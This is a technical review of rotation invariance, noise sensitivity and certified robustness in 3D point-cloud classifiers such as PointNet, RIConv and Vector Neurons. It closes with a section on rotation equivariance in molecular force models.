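Five of the ten networks are unconstrained: PointNet, PointNet++, DGCNN, PointMLP and PointTransformer. Three belong to the RIConv family (RIConv, RIConv++ and RISurConv), and two are Vector Neurons networks. The objects come from the computer-drawn collections ModelNet40 and ShapeNet, product scans from ABO, and real scans from ScanObjectNN and S3DIS. The default training rotated objects by up to about 80° around the vertical axis and by 40° and 30° around the other two, so the unconstrained networks were also trained on tilted objects.

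The main measure is embedding drift. An embedding z(x) is the list of numbers that a network computes for object x just before its last layer picks a class. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point the same way and falls as they diverge. Drift compares a mild disturbance with a harsh one:

$$D=\cos\big(z(x),\,z(T_{\text{mild}}x)\big)-\cos\big(z(x),\,z(T_{\text{harsh}}x)\big).$$

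The mild rotation is 80° and the harsh one is 120°. If the similarity to the original is 0.90 at 80° and 0.64 at 120°, D is 0.90 − 0.64 = 0.26. For noise, every coordinate receives a random error with a standard deviation σ of 0.005 or 0.05, on objects of radius 1.

A network can have zero drift without being invariant, because D is also 0 when rotations of 80° and 120° disturb its embeddings equally. PointMLP has no built-in invariance, yet it showed no significant drift under rotation about the vertical axis on two of the five collections. PointNet had negative drift (−0.210) on ModelNet40 for one horizontal axis, which means its embeddings were closer to the original after the larger rotation.

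For each of 250 combinations of network, collection and disturbance, the researchers used a one-sided paired t test to check whether the mean drift was above zero. They fixed the tests in advance and used 217 to 740 objects per combination, aiming for an 80% chance of detecting a drift of 0.05. They later recalculated that chance from the observed variation for the eight networks other than the Vector Neurons pair. It was at least 97% for every null result except an inconclusive one for PointNet. They also tested whether the similarity changes across five angles from 20° to 120°, which partly makes up for the weakness of D.

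### Where the invariance holds

The table gives ModelNet40 results. Yaw is rotation about the vertical axis. The last two columns give accuracy in per cent at σ = 0.05, first after ordinary training and then after training with an added invariance loss.

| Network | Yaw drift | Noise drift | Accuracy with noise | With noise, after invariance loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 0.259 | 0.143 | 71.7 | 84.0 |
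| PointNet++ | 0.066 | 0.454 | 49.7 | 72.0 |
| DGCNN | 0.169 | 0.105 | 84.7 | 81.3 |
| PointMLP | 0.023 | 0.264 | 58.0 | 85.0 |
| PointTransformer | 0.092 | 0.149 | 73.0 | 85.0 |
| RIConv | 0.000 | 0.447 | 43.7 | 82.3 |
| RIConv++ | 0.000 | 0.537 | 30.3 | 83.0 |
| RISurConv | 0.002 | 0.529 | 36.7 | 43.3 |
| VN-PointNet | 0.000 | 0.332 | 52.0 | 73.7 |
| VN-DGCNN | 0.000 | 0.154 | 69.7 | 71.7 |

The two Vector Neurons networks drifted by less than 0.0001 in all 30 of their rotation tests, across three axes and five collections. On ModelNet40, one network scored 84.7% and the other 85.7%, both before rotation and after a 120° turn. RIConv showed no significant drift in any of its 15 tests.

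RIConv++ passed the yaw test on ModelNet40, with a mean drift of −0.0005 (p = 0.76). Across all 15 rotation tests, however, it drifted significantly in six, compared with about one expected by chance. The drifts are tiny, between 0.002 and 0.004. In the second test, its similarity depended on the angle in all 15 cases, as did RISurConv's.

Such small changes can affect accuracy. In a later experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues rotated 300 ModelNet40 test objects through full circles and classified them with networks trained with the invariance loss. Depending on the angle, RIConv++ classified between 272 (90.7%) and 284 (94.7%) objects correctly, so at least 12 objects were right in one orientation and wrong in another. RIConv's total varied by at least ten objects. At every angle, VN-PointNet classified exactly 262 objects correctly and VN-DGCNN exactly 253.

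The narrow bands do not confirm exact invariance for the RIConv family, although the researchers read them as confirming it for all five networks. An attacker who could choose among those orientations would succeed on at least 4% of the objects that RIConv++ can classify correctly, when its design should make that figure zero.

The benchmark doesn't identify the cause. Random starts in the sampling step could produce such changes, though the researchers describe each pass as deterministic. Ties or sign choices in the local reference axes could also cause them. Running the networks repeatedly on unrotated objects would show whether rotation is responsible at all.

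### Why noise hurts more

On ModelNet40, RIConv++ had a noise drift of 0.537, about five times DGCNN's 0.105. The RIConv family ranked among the most noise-sensitive networks on four of the five collections. The ranking was less clear on S3DIS, where PointNet++ was the most sensitive. PointNet++ also drifted slightly more than RIConv on ModelNet40, so a network can be sensitive to noise without being invariant.

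Chowdhury and colleagues attribute the drawback of the RIConv family to its local reference axes. These methods compute each axis from a few neighbouring points, for instance as the perpendicular to the surface they lie on. If 1,024 points cover an object with a surface area of 4, they are about 0.06 apart, and the two neighbours on either side of a point are about 0.12 apart. Noise with σ = 0.05 in each neighbour's height produces a typical error of 0.07 in their height difference, which tilts the line between them by arctan(0.07/0.12) ≈ 30°. With σ = 0.005, the tilt would be only about 3°.

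Using more neighbours reduces the error, but the error in a tilted axis carries over to every angle measured from it. Most of RIConv++'s input consists of angles, which depend on directions that noise disturbs. PointNet takes the coordinates directly, and the same noise shifts them by only about 5% of the object's radius.

Local axes can't fully explain the extra drift under noise, because Vector Neurons networks don't use them and usually drifted more too. Each of these networks is a version of an ordinary one, which allows a closer comparison. VN-DGCNN drifted more than DGCNN on all five collections, and VN-PointNet drifted more than PointNet on four. On ModelNet40, the increase was modest for DGCNN (0.105 to 0.154) and large for PointNet (0.143 to 0.332), so it evidently depends on the network as well as on the invariance.

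### Aligning objects by PCA at test time

A less demanding way to achieve invariance is to leave the trained network unchanged and rotate each test object to its PCA axes first. Chowdhury and colleagues used each object's asymmetry to fix the signs of its axes. They then classified the object by comparing its embedding with the average embedding of each class, computed from objects aligned in the same way.

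Adding PCA alignment to already trained networks lowered accuracy on unrotated objects from 91.3% to 73.7%, averaged over the five unconstrained networks. PointNet lost 32 percentage points and PointMLP only 4. Much of the drop probably came from unfamiliar poses, since the networks had never trained on aligned objects. The results are therefore little guide to how well PCA would work as part of a network's design.

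With noise of 0.05, alignment lowered average accuracy from 68.3% to 52.7%. The researchers conclude that alignment introduces the noise sensitivity seen in the RIConv family, because noise disturbs the PCA axes. Their averages only weakly support this. Noise lowered average accuracy by 23 points without alignment and by 21 points with it, so the aligned networks' lower accuracy on noisy objects mostly reflects their lower accuracy on clean ones. Only DGCNN lost clearly more accuracy to noise with alignment (16 points) than without it (9 points).

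A rough calculation also suggests that whole-object axes are fairly stable. Noise of equal size in every direction adds the same amount to each eigenvalue, which doesn't turn the axes. With 1,024 points, the random remainder in the covariance is about 0.001. If two eigenvalues differ by 0.05, this remainder turns their axes by about 1°, so large errors should occur only when eigenvalues or signs are nearly tied.

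### Asking for invariance in training

The noise cost might be inherent in invariance or might come from the way the networks were trained. To separate these, Chowdhury and colleagues retrained all ten with an invariance loss, which penalises any difference between the embeddings of an object and its disturbed copies:

$$\mathcal L=\text{CE}\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\sum_{k}\Big(1-\cos\big(z(x),\,z(T_kx)\big)\Big).$$

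CE is the usual classification loss for the correct class y. The three disturbances T_k are a uniformly random rotation, noise, and the removal of points hidden from a random viewpoint. The weight λ was 0.5. If λ is too large, a network can satisfy the penalty by giving every object nearly the same embedding. At λ = 2, PointNet++'s noise drift fell to 0.009, but its accuracy on clean objects also fell to 47.3%.

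At the normal weight, RIConv++'s accuracy under heavy noise rose from 30.3% to 83.0%, about level with the best unconstrained networks. Most of its weakness to noise therefore came from how it was trained. RISurConv, the exception, failed to train with any of the three random seeds, but it trained successfully in a separate run that phased in the penalty over the first ten epochs.

These gains were measured on the kinds of disturbance the networks trained on. For an independent test, the researchers used ModelNet40-C, which *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition Against Common Corruptions* (2022) built by damaging the ModelNet40 test objects in 15 ways at five levels of severity, for a total of 185,100 point clouds. *Desensitizing for Improving Corruption Robustness in Point Cloud Classification through Adversarial Training* (2025) groups the types of damage into transformations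 such as rotation and shear, changes in density such as missing surfaces, and noise. Rotation is only one of the 15 types, so the overall score is a weak measure of invariance.

A similar collection, ModelNet-C, has just seven types of damage and uses only small rotations. *Benchmarking and Analyzing Point Cloud Classification under Corruptions* (2022) justifies the small rotations by noting that real objects mostly appear from common viewpoints. Testing only small rotations is reasonable for a household robot but would miss most isometry attacks.

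On ModelNet40-C, invariance-trained RIConv++ averaged 82.1% over three training runs and invariance-trained PointNet++ averaged 82.3%. The top-scoring network changed with the random seed. The Vector Neurons networks scored about 60%, near the bottom, and invariance training did not reliably help them. Exact rotation invariance evidently does not make a network robust in general.

The disturbed copies contributed more to the largest gains than the penalty did. Training on the same copies without the penalty raised accuracy on the two kinds of missing surface by 17.0 and 12.3 percentage points, compared with 13.4 and 10.5 with the penalty. But training without the penalty also lowered accuracy on ModelNet40-C's rotated objects by 5.4 points on average, compared with 1.3 with it.

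For unconstrained networks, the penalty did not guarantee correct answers at large angles, since two similar embeddings can still lie on opposite sides of a class boundary. DGCNN classified 93.7% of unrotated objects correctly but only 69.7% after a 120° turn about the vertical axis, although the penalty had used rotations from all of SO(3). PointMLP's accuracy fell by only 2.4 points.

### The full-circle sweep

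Chowdhury and colleagues therefore widened the rotations in the labelled training data as well, to ±270° about each of the three axes. They kept the invariance loss and retrained the five unconstrained networks. They then rotated each of the 300 test objects through 360° in 10° steps, about the three coordinate axes and one random axis.

Accuracy stayed roughly flat for every network. On average, it was lower than RIConv++'s by 3.7 percentage points for PointMLP, 7.6 for DGCNN, 8.0 for PointTransformer, 9.1 for PointNet and 10.4 for PointNet++. PointNet++ was already 10.3 points behind before any rotation. An earlier sweep with only 30 objects seemed to show that the unconstrained networks fell behind at particular angles, but this pattern disappeared with the larger sample.

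The gaps reflect differences in accuracy more than in invariance. VN-PointNet and VN-DGCNN, whose predictions barely change with rotation, were also 5.4 and 8.4 points behind RIConv++, and both scored below PointMLP.

Training on wider rotations lowered DGCNN's accuracy on unrotated objects from 95.0% to 84.7%, and under heavy noise from 87.3% to 72.0%. The loss due to noise thus grew from 7.7 to 12.7 points, so learned invariance, too, can make a classifier more sensitive to noise.

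The researchers also report that accuracy was as good at angles between the 30° training steps as at the steps themselves, and take this as evidence of interpolation. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the invariance loss had already trained the networks on rotations at every angle, though not to predict the correct class.

### Why a flat average is not a worst case

If a network's accuracy is 85% at every rotation angle, it could be failing on the same 15% of objects each time, or every object could fail at some angles. Its worst-case accuracy could therefore be anywhere from zero to 85%.

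On images, a classifier's average accuracy over rotations can be far higher than its worst-case accuracy, and the size of the gap can't be predicted from the average. Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Strategy to Provable Invariance via Orbit Mapping*, rotated each test image through 360° in 1° steps. A network trained on randomly rotated CIFAR10 images averaged 76.0% over all angles, but its worst-case accuracy was only 44.7%. On skin-lesion images, the drop was much smaller, from 90.8% to 82.3%.

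For the 3D sweep, one could count how many objects each network classifies correctly at all 144 combinations of axis and angle. Chowdhury and colleagues have released the trained networks, so this would take little effort. The count would still give only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy.

In two dimensions, a single circle contains every rotation, but the sweep follows only four circles through SO(3), the three-dimensional set of 3D rotations. The rotations within an angle θ of one such circle make up a fraction sin²(θ/2) of SO(3), or about 0.8% for 10°, so the four circles come within 10° of only about 3% of all orientations. Testing a rotation within 10° of every orientation would take at least 3,550 rotations per object, about 25 times as many as the sweep used. Gradient methods are not a dependable shortcut, since Engstrom and colleagues found that they do not reliably locate the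 worst rotations of images.

The choice of objects also limits the results. The benchmark uses ten of ModelNet40's 40 classes and only seven classes from S3DIS. On ten other ModelNet40 classes, accuracy on clean objects dropped from 89.0% to 71.7% for PointNet++ and from 90.1% to 81.9% for RIConv++. The absolute scores are therefore not comparable with results on the full ModelNet40 collection.

The benchmark also leaves out bottles, vases and cones. Round shapes like these can produce ties in the rules for choosing axes, so the benchmark provides little evidence about the objects on which an invariant design is most likely to fail in practice.

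### Does invariance weaken resistance to small changes?

Built-in invariance can limit how far an object is from the class boundary. An invariant classifier must keep every rotated copy of a lamp on one side of the boundary and every rotated copy of a chair on the other. The lamp can therefore be no farther from the boundary than it is from the closest rotated chair, which is the action-induced distance. An unconstrained classifier only has to separate the poses in its data, and these can be much farther apart, though a trained network may not use that extra room.

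In *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) worked out a simple case for image shifts. One class is a white dot (pixel value 1) and the other a black dot (−1), both on a grey background (0). A linear classifier that must ignore the dot's position has to weight all d pixels equally, so it can use only the total brightness. Requiring this invariance shrinks the margin, the gap between the classes in the direction the classifier uses, from 2 to 2/√d, which is about 0.07 for a 28 by 28 pixel image.

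The effect of shift invariance on robustness depends on the data. In one artificial dataset of random patterns, a fully connected network withstood changes about three times as large as a shift-invariant one did (0.113 against 0.033). In another, made of waves whose shifted copies are combinations of the same few waves, the shift-invariant network was about twice as robust (0.272 against 0.129). Singla and colleagues also found that less shift-invariant networks tended to be more robust on real images, but those networks differed in other ways.

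A similar conflict arises with rotation. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) constructs a task with one strong feature and many weak ones. A model robust to small changes in every pixel relies on the strong feature, because such changes can overwhelm the weak ones. But a small rotation or shift can hide the strong feature among the others. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, prove for a related task that accuracy under random rotation and accuracy under small worst-case changes cannot both approach 100%. Both proofs show that a trade-off is unavoidable in an artificial task, which leaves open whether it is unavoidable when classifying objects such as chairs and lamps.

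Kamath and colleagues trained a standard image network on CIFAR10 to resist small pixel changes, and it scored 44.9% under attack and 33.1% under random rotation. Adding rotated images to the training raised the rotation score to 53.7% but lowered the attack score to 32.8%. They then tried increasing the size of both the rotations and the pixel changes gradually during training. The best-balanced version improved both scores, to 63.0% under rotation and 37.2% under attack. Part of the apparent trade-off therefore came from the training schedule, though the attack score remained below the original 44.9%.

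*Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (Wang, Uddin and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, reports that adding rotation- and scale-equivariant layers to image networks made them more resistant to small pixel changes without adversarial training. The best design runs these layers alongside ordinary ones and combines the results, so the network as a whole need not be equivariant. The paper's theory shows that an equivariant network is equally sensitive at every rotated copy of an image, but this doesn't make it less sensitive overall. The results support the use of equivariant features but don't refute the idea that full invariance reduces robustness.

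In *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018) found that equivariant image networks were significantly less vulnerable to geometric attacks, including rotations, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

The image studies mostly searched for the most harmful small change, while the 3D benchmark added random noise, so their numbers can't be compared directly. Both found that training has a large influence.

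## Certificates: proofs that no rotation in a range changes a prediction

A certificate proves, for one object and one model, that no rotation in a stated range changes the predicted class. An attack that tries a thousand rotations and fails does not prove this, because an untested rotation might still change the prediction. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) describes a certified classifier as one that returns a radius within which its prediction stays the same, or abstains if it cannot establish one.

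Most proofs rely on pessimistic bounds, so they can fail on an object that the model would classify correctly at every angle. Abstaining is therefore not evidence of a weakness. Certified accuracy is the share of test objects that a model provably classifies correctly throughout the range. Worst-case accuracy over that range is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under attack.

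### 3DCertify and bounds on rotated coordinates

*Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) presented 3DCertify, the first certifier for 3D point-cloud models that handles rotation. It checks a whole interval of angles at once.

1. It encloses each rotated coordinate between two straight lines, one that never falls below the true value and one that never rises above it.
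2. It passes these bounds through the network layer by layer, so that every intermediate number gets its own upper and lower bound.
3. It checks whether the correct class has the highest score everywhere within the final bounds. If so, no angle in the interval can change the answer.

The rim point of the example cone, (0.3, 0.4, 0), illustrates the first step. Turning it by θ about the vertical axis gives it an x-coordinate of 0.3 cos θ − 0.4 sin θ. Near θ = 0 this is close to the line 0.3 − 0.4θ, with θ in radians, and Taylor's theorem gives the error exactly:

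$$R=\tfrac12\,(-0.3\cos\xi+0.4\sin\xi)\,\theta^2\quad\text{for some }\xi\text{ between }0\text{ and }\theta.$$

Over ±90°, the cosine lies between 0 and 1 and the sine between −1 and 1, so the error lies between −0.86 and 0.49. The two lines are therefore 1.36 apart, although the coordinate only varies between −0.4 and 0.5. Over ±1°, they are about 0.00005 apart. This is why 3DCertify cuts a wide range into pieces of 2° and certifies each separately.

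PointNet's max pooling is harder to bound. Suppose one value lies between −1 and 0.25 and another, x₂, lies between 0 and 1. An earlier method bounded their maximum by 1, whatever x₂ was. Lorenz and colleagues use the bound 0.25 + 0.75x₂, which drops to 0.25 when x₂ is 0. Computing such bounds for thousands of values together would take too long, so 3DCertify pools up to ten at a time and then pools the results. The bounds still lose some precision, and they lose more when the cloud has more points. For rotations of ±3° about the vertical, without splitting the range, Lorenz and colleagues certified 93.5% of correctly classified objects with 64 points, but only 37.1% with 1,024.

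The main 3DCertify results use 64 points and a PointNet trained on objects rotated about the vertical axis. 3DCertify certified 95.7% of the correctly classified objects for rotations of ±60° about that axis. It certified 72.8% for rotations of ±2° about all three axes, and 58.7% for ±5°. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 92 correctly classified objects, in which case each object would count for about one percentage point.

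The computation needed to certify a three-axis range grows quickly with the size of the range. A range of ±5° takes five pieces per axis, or 125 boxes of angles, each covering ±1° per axis. Covering all of SO(3) with boxes of that size would take about 2.9 million. Bigger boxes aren't an option, because a single box of ±1° per axis certified 73.9% of objects and one of ±1.5° certified only 8.7%.

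Lorenz and colleagues also had to remove PointNet's T-Nets, because certifiers of this kind cannot compute efficient bounds for them. This is probably because a T-Net multiplies the coordinates by a matrix that itself depends on the coordinates, and linear bounds on products are loose. If two numbers each lie between 0 and 1, the best linear upper and lower bounds on their product are 0.5 apart when both numbers are 0.5. PointNet applies this multiplication to every point, and later layers can widen the gap.

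Zhao and colleagues report a 95% success rate with rotations as small as ±2.81° for CTRI, an attack that also deforms the object. Lorenz and colleagues cite this rate as if it were for rotation alone, and infer that certificates for the same model could not reach much further. Rotation alone succeeded on only 5.5% of objects, so the attack results do not rule out certifying most objects at this angle. Even at ±5.63°, rotation alone succeeded on 18.0%, so up to 82% might be robust. 3DCertify certified only 58.7% at ±5°, and loose bounds may account for much of the shortfall. The comparison is rough because Zhao and colleagues attacked a different PointNet with 2,048 points.

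### Randomized smoothing about one axis

Randomized smoothing avoids bounding the network's layers. It turns any classifier into a new one that takes a vote: it changes the input at random many times, classifies each copy and returns the most common class. Chu, Li and Li (2022), in *TPC*, applied this to rotations and other changes of 3D objects. For rotation about a fixed axis, the random change is an extra turn by an angle drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The vote cannot change if the attacker's angle α satisfies

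$$|\alpha|\le\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Here p_A is a lower bound on the winning class's share of the vote, p_B is an upper bound on the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 20°, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the certificate covers rotations of up to 25.6°.

The proof works because angles about one axis add. If the attacker turns the object by α and the classifier then turns it by a random ε, the total is α + ε, so the attack shifts the bell curve of angles by α. When α is small enough, the old and new curves overlap so much that no classifier with those vote shares could change its majority. The argument uses only the vote shares, so it also holds for classifiers with a T-Net, and the bounds don't loosen for larger point clouds.

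The guarantee applies to the voting classifier, not the original network, and every prediction requires many runs of that network. The guarantee is also statistical, unlike 3DCertify's deterministic proofs, because the program estimates the vote shares from a sample. Chu and colleagues set the confidence at 99.9%.

### Why general rotations need a different proof

Angles about different axes don't add this way. A 10° turn about the x-axis followed by a 10° turn about the y-axis equals a single turn of about 14.1°, around an axis tilted 3.5° out of the plane of the x- and y-axes. If a classifier adds random rotations about all axes, an attacker's rotation distorts the distribution of those rotations instead of just shifting it, and the simple formula no longer applies.

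Chu and colleagues get around this by adding the random noise to the points' coordinates. Smoothing then guarantees that the vote stays the same for every cloud within some distance of the one tested. They test the cloud at a grid of rotations covering the desired range and show that, at every rotation in between, the cloud lies within the proven distance of one they tested.

The last step works because a rotation by a small angle can't move a cloud far. If ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of all the points' squared distances from the centre, a rotation by θ′ moves the cloud by at most θ′‖x‖. For a range of up to R about any axis, they require at every grid rotation j that

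$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A^{(j)})-\Phi^{-1}(p_B^{(j)})\Big)\;\ge\;\pi\sqrt{\frac{\delta^2}{4}+\frac{\eta^2R^2}{8}}\;\|x\|.$$

In this formula, σ is the size of the coordinate noise, δ is the spacing of the grid's rotation angles, and η is the spacing of its axes. The left side is the proven distance, and the right side is an upper bound on the interpolation error, which is the distance from any rotation in the range to the nearest one tested. A finer grid shrinks the right side but requires more votes.

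The table compares the two methods on PointNets with 64 points. The 3DCertify figures are lower than those above because Chu and colleagues converted them to shares of all objects, apparently by multiplying by the network's accuracy of about 85%.

| Rotations covered | 3DCertify, certified accuracy (%) | TPC, certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical axis, ±20° | 81.8 | 84.2 |
| Vertical axis, ±60° | 81.0 | 83.8 |
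| Vertical axis, ±180° | – | 81.3 |
| Three axes, ±2° each | 61.6 | 81.4 |
| Three axes, ±5° each | 49.6 | 69.2 |
| Any axis, up to 5° | – | 78.5 |
| Any axis, up to 10° | – | 69.2 |
| Any axis, up to 15° | – | 55.5 |

The ±180° row is the most complete result because it covers every possible rotation about the vertical axis. For 95.2% of the test objects, the proof shows that no such rotation changes the network's prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. Most of the gap between certified accuracy and 100% therefore comes from the network's own errors. For arbitrary axes, certified accuracy falls by 23 percentage points between 5° and 15°. When an object isn't certified, these figures don't show whether a rotation would fool the network or the proof was too weak.

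TPC's lead over 3DCertify at ±5° about three axes comes partly from how the networks were trained. Chu and colleagues trained theirs on randomly transformed objects, with an extra penalty for inconsistent answers, whereas Lorenz and colleagues trained theirs on rotations about only one axis. Running both certifiers on the same trained network would show how much the training and the proof technique each contribute, although TPC would still certify the voting classifier and 3DCertify the network itself.

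TPC works well on larger clouds when the rotation is about one axis. At ±180°, its certified accuracy is 81.3% with 64 points and 83.8% with 1,024. Larger clouds are likely to be harder to certify against general rotations. Sixteen times as many points make ‖x‖ about four times as large, so if the proven distance stays the same, the grid must be four times finer in each of its three dimensions, with 64 times as many rotations to test per object.

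### Four networks under 3DeformRS

*3DeformRS* also smooths over rotation angles, but it draws them uniformly between −λ and λ. It certifies rotations of up to λ(p_A − p_B). For rotations about several axes, this limit applies to the sum of the absolute angles. With 1,024 points per object, it certified every correctly classified object for rotations within ±3° about the vertical axis, while 3DCertify certified 37.1% with the same network weights. On one processor, 3DeformRS took about 40 seconds for each value of λ it tried, while 3DCertify took about 13,000 seconds for a range of ±1° and 89,000 for ±10°.

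On ModelNet40, the PointNet trained with rotations about the vertical axis had an average certified radius of 2.64 radians (151°) about that axis. CurveNet, a more accurate network trained without rotations, had an average of 0.76 radians (44°). For rotations about all three axes, CurveNet had the larger average radius, at 0.34 radians (19°) compared with 0.21 radians (12°) for PointNet.

The three-axis radii may not protect against a rotated object, however. The theorem compares votes in which the classifier's random angles are added to different starting angles. In an attack, the classifier instead applies its random rotation to an object that has already been rotated. Rotating twice is the same as adding the angles when there is only one axis, but not when there are three. For example, swapping the order of two 10° turns about perpendicular axes changes the result by about 1.7°. The discrepancy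 is small at these angles, but a proof would have to allow for it, as TPC's does.

### What exact invariance adds

An exactly invariant classifier needs a certificate only against rotation combined with a small change of shape, since rotation alone cannot change its prediction. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (Schuchardt and Günnemann, 2022) proves that an ordinary certificate covers the combined case.

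Suppose a certificate shows that the classifier f gives the same class to every cloud Z within a distance r of the original cloud X. If X′ is a rotated copy of such a Z, then f(X′) = f(Z) because f is invariant to rotation, and f(Z) = f(X) by the certificate, so f(X′) = f(X). The guarantee therefore covers every cloud whose action-induced distance from X is less than r.

They tested the idea on PointNet and DGCNN, using PCA alignment and averaging the class scores over all possible poses. They shifted the points of each test object by a total distance of 0.1, added a rotation of up to 10°, and measured how often a certificate still held. The rate fell almost to zero at 2° without using invariance, but barely changed up to 10° when invariance was used.

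The sudden drop occurs because a 2° turn moves a typical object farther than ordinary smoothing can certify. The clouds have an average ‖x‖ of 19.17, so a 2° turn about a typical axis moves one by about 0.55. With noise of 0.1 and 10,000 samples, the largest distance that smoothing can certify at 99.9% confidence is about 0.32, even if every vote goes to the correct class.

Schuchardt and Günnemann also derived the strongest certificate possible from the vote shares and the invariance alone. In theory it covers more than the simple argument for rotations, but in this experiment it certified no additional samples.

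Schuchardt and colleagues extended the result in 2023 to outputs that should rotate with the input, such as forces. When a model has the symmetries of its task, their definition of robustness does not depend on the rotation g. Any method that certifies robustness to small changes therefore also covers every rotated copy of the changed inputs, without extra computation.

### When smoothing keeps the symmetry

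Smoothing creates a new model, which may lack the original's equivariance. Schuchardt and colleagues prove that the smoothed model keeps it if two further steps are equivariant.

- The noise must turn with the input. Adding noise to a rotated cloud has to give the same distribution as adding noise to the original and then rotating it. Gaussian noise of equal size in every direction meets this condition, but noise that is larger vertically does not.
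- The rule that combines the noisy outputs must turn with them. A majority vote over class labels is safe because labels don't change under rotation.

For vector outputs, taking the median of each coordinate separately breaks rotation equivariance. Suppose three noisy runs give the 2D vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), so the median is (0, 0). After a 45° turn the vectors are about (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) and (0, 0), and the median becomes about (0, 0.71). Its length has changed, which a rotation cannot do. An average would preserve equivariance, but certifying an average requires known limits on the outputs. For forces, the method uses center smoothing, which returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs. Rotating all the outputs rotates that ball and its centre with them.

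Their point-cloud experiment certifies predictions against shifts of individual points in an unordered cloud. It used a PointNet with a T-Net and a DGCNN. Neither network is invariant to rotation, so the results provide no evidence about rotated objects. With noise of 0.05, the networks had average accuracies of 88% and 90.4%. Raising the noise to 0.25 extended the certified distance but reduced the accuracies to 75.5% and 79.9%.

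The molecular experiment does include rotations. The researchers trained DimeNet++, an equivariant model, to predict the forces on atoms in MD17, a collection of eight sets of molecular configurations. They bounded, with 99% confidence, how much the predictions could change if the atoms shifted by a total of up to 2 femtometres and the whole molecule rotated by any amount. On average, the bounds were 2 to 13 times smaller than the model's ordinary test errors, which ranged from 0.19 to 0.74 kcal/mol/Å.

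A shift of 2 femtometres, however, is only 0.00002 Å, about 75,000 times shorter than a carbon–carbon bond. Schuchardt and colleagues mainly intend the guarantee for measurement errors and errors from earlier simulation steps, not for malicious changes. Adding more noise extends the certified distance, but the bound on the forces grows roughly in proportion.

Of two other models, the more accurate one had weaker stability guarantees. SphereNet had smaller test errors than SchNet, but its force bounds averaged 0.35 to 1.61 kcal/mol/Å, depending on the molecule, compared with 0.04 to 0.12 for SchNet.

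The appendix also reports two attacks. One shifts the points of a cloud by a single gradient step to fool PointNet, and the other changes node attributes in a graph. Neither uses a rotation, so they don't test whether the equivariant models keep their guarantee when an object turns.

### Rounding errors

These theorems assume exact arithmetic, so rounding can make a certificate false. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) constructs a simple classifier for which ordinary smoothing produces wrong certificates, and proposes a version that remains valid. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) uses rounding to find violations of certified guarantees. Its remedy is interval arithmetic, which tracks upper and lower limits for every computed number, but the paper demonstrates this remedy only for linear models and exact certification methods.

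Rounding the coordinates of a rotated cloud matters little if the certificate also covers changes of shape, but a proof of invariance alone leaves no margin for rounding errors. In 32-bit arithmetic, the errors in a cloud of 1,024 points add up to a distance of roughly 0.000003, far below a certified distance of 0.1.

Errors inside the model are more serious, because invariance-based certificates are valid only if the program is invariant. If a PCA step picks a different pose for a rotated copy and the class changes, the certificate is void. Averaging over all possible poses removes the sign problem, but not the problem of equal eigenvalues. Smoothing probably helps, because random noise makes exact ties very unlikely, so rounding would determine the pose in only a few of the noisy copies. No experiment in these papers tests this by rotating certified objects and checking whether the predictions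 change.

### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers use "certificate" for several different guarantees. Zhou, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain*, certify predictions against small shifts of individual points. Their method splits a cloud into overlapping parts according to how its shape varies and takes a majority vote over the parts. Chu and colleagues had already certified 70.8% of 64-point objects against shifts of total size 0.1, although Zhou and colleagues describe their framework as the first, to their knowledge, to certify against continuous shifts of this kind. For rigid motions, Zhou and colleagues cite only 3DCertify and 3DeformRS.

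*CP$^2$* (2025) tests rotated ModelNet40 objects. It combines canonicalization with conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible classes and aims to include the right one in 95% of cases. This guarantee holds only on average, so an attacker could still pick a rotation for which the set omits the right class. *Certified World Models* (2026) gives a certificate over SO(3) for an equivariant model that predicts how a constructed point cloud will change over time. The model's prediction error stays flat across rotations, but this doesn't certify a classifier's answer for a given object.

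*Certified geometric robustness* (2026) certifies networks against image rotation, where the proof must account for pixel resampling. Wang and colleagues report certified bounds for equivariant image networks using CLEVER scores, but these bounds are estimates from sampled gradients, not proofs.

The strongest certificates for rotated point clouds still appear to date from 2022. The largest range TPC certifies for an unconstrained network is 15° about arbitrary axes, which covers about one in 1,050 orientations. Covering all of SO(3) at the same grid spacing would therefore require roughly a thousand times as many rotations per object.

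## Molecular models: how far predictions move when a molecule is rotated

Molecular models mostly predict quantities, such as energies or forces, so rotating the input usually shifts the prediction slightly rather than producing a wrong label. For several recent models, the average shift is small compared with the model's ordinary error, though the shift for a single atom can be much larger. These results come from sampled rotations rather than a search for the most harmful one, so they measure sensitivity to rotation but not an attack success rate.

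### Why energy stays fixed and forces turn

The energy E of an isolated molecule does not depend on its orientation, because a rotation R changes none of the distances between its atoms. If x lists the atoms' positions, then E(Rx) = E(x). This would no longer hold in an external electric field, because rotating the molecule alone would change its orientation relative to the field.

The rule for forces follows from the rule for energy. The force on an atom is the negative gradient of the energy, F(x) = −∇E(x). Differentiating both sides of E(Rx) = E(x) gives

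$$R^{\top}\nabla E(Rx)=\nabla E(x),\qquad\text{so}\qquad F(Rx)=R\,F(x).$$

If a stretched bond along the x-axis pulls an atom with force (1, 0, 0), the force must be (0, 1, 0) after the molecule makes a quarter turn about the z-axis. A model that predicts the first force correctly but returns (0, 0.97, 0.05) after the turn has a rotational error of about 0.06.

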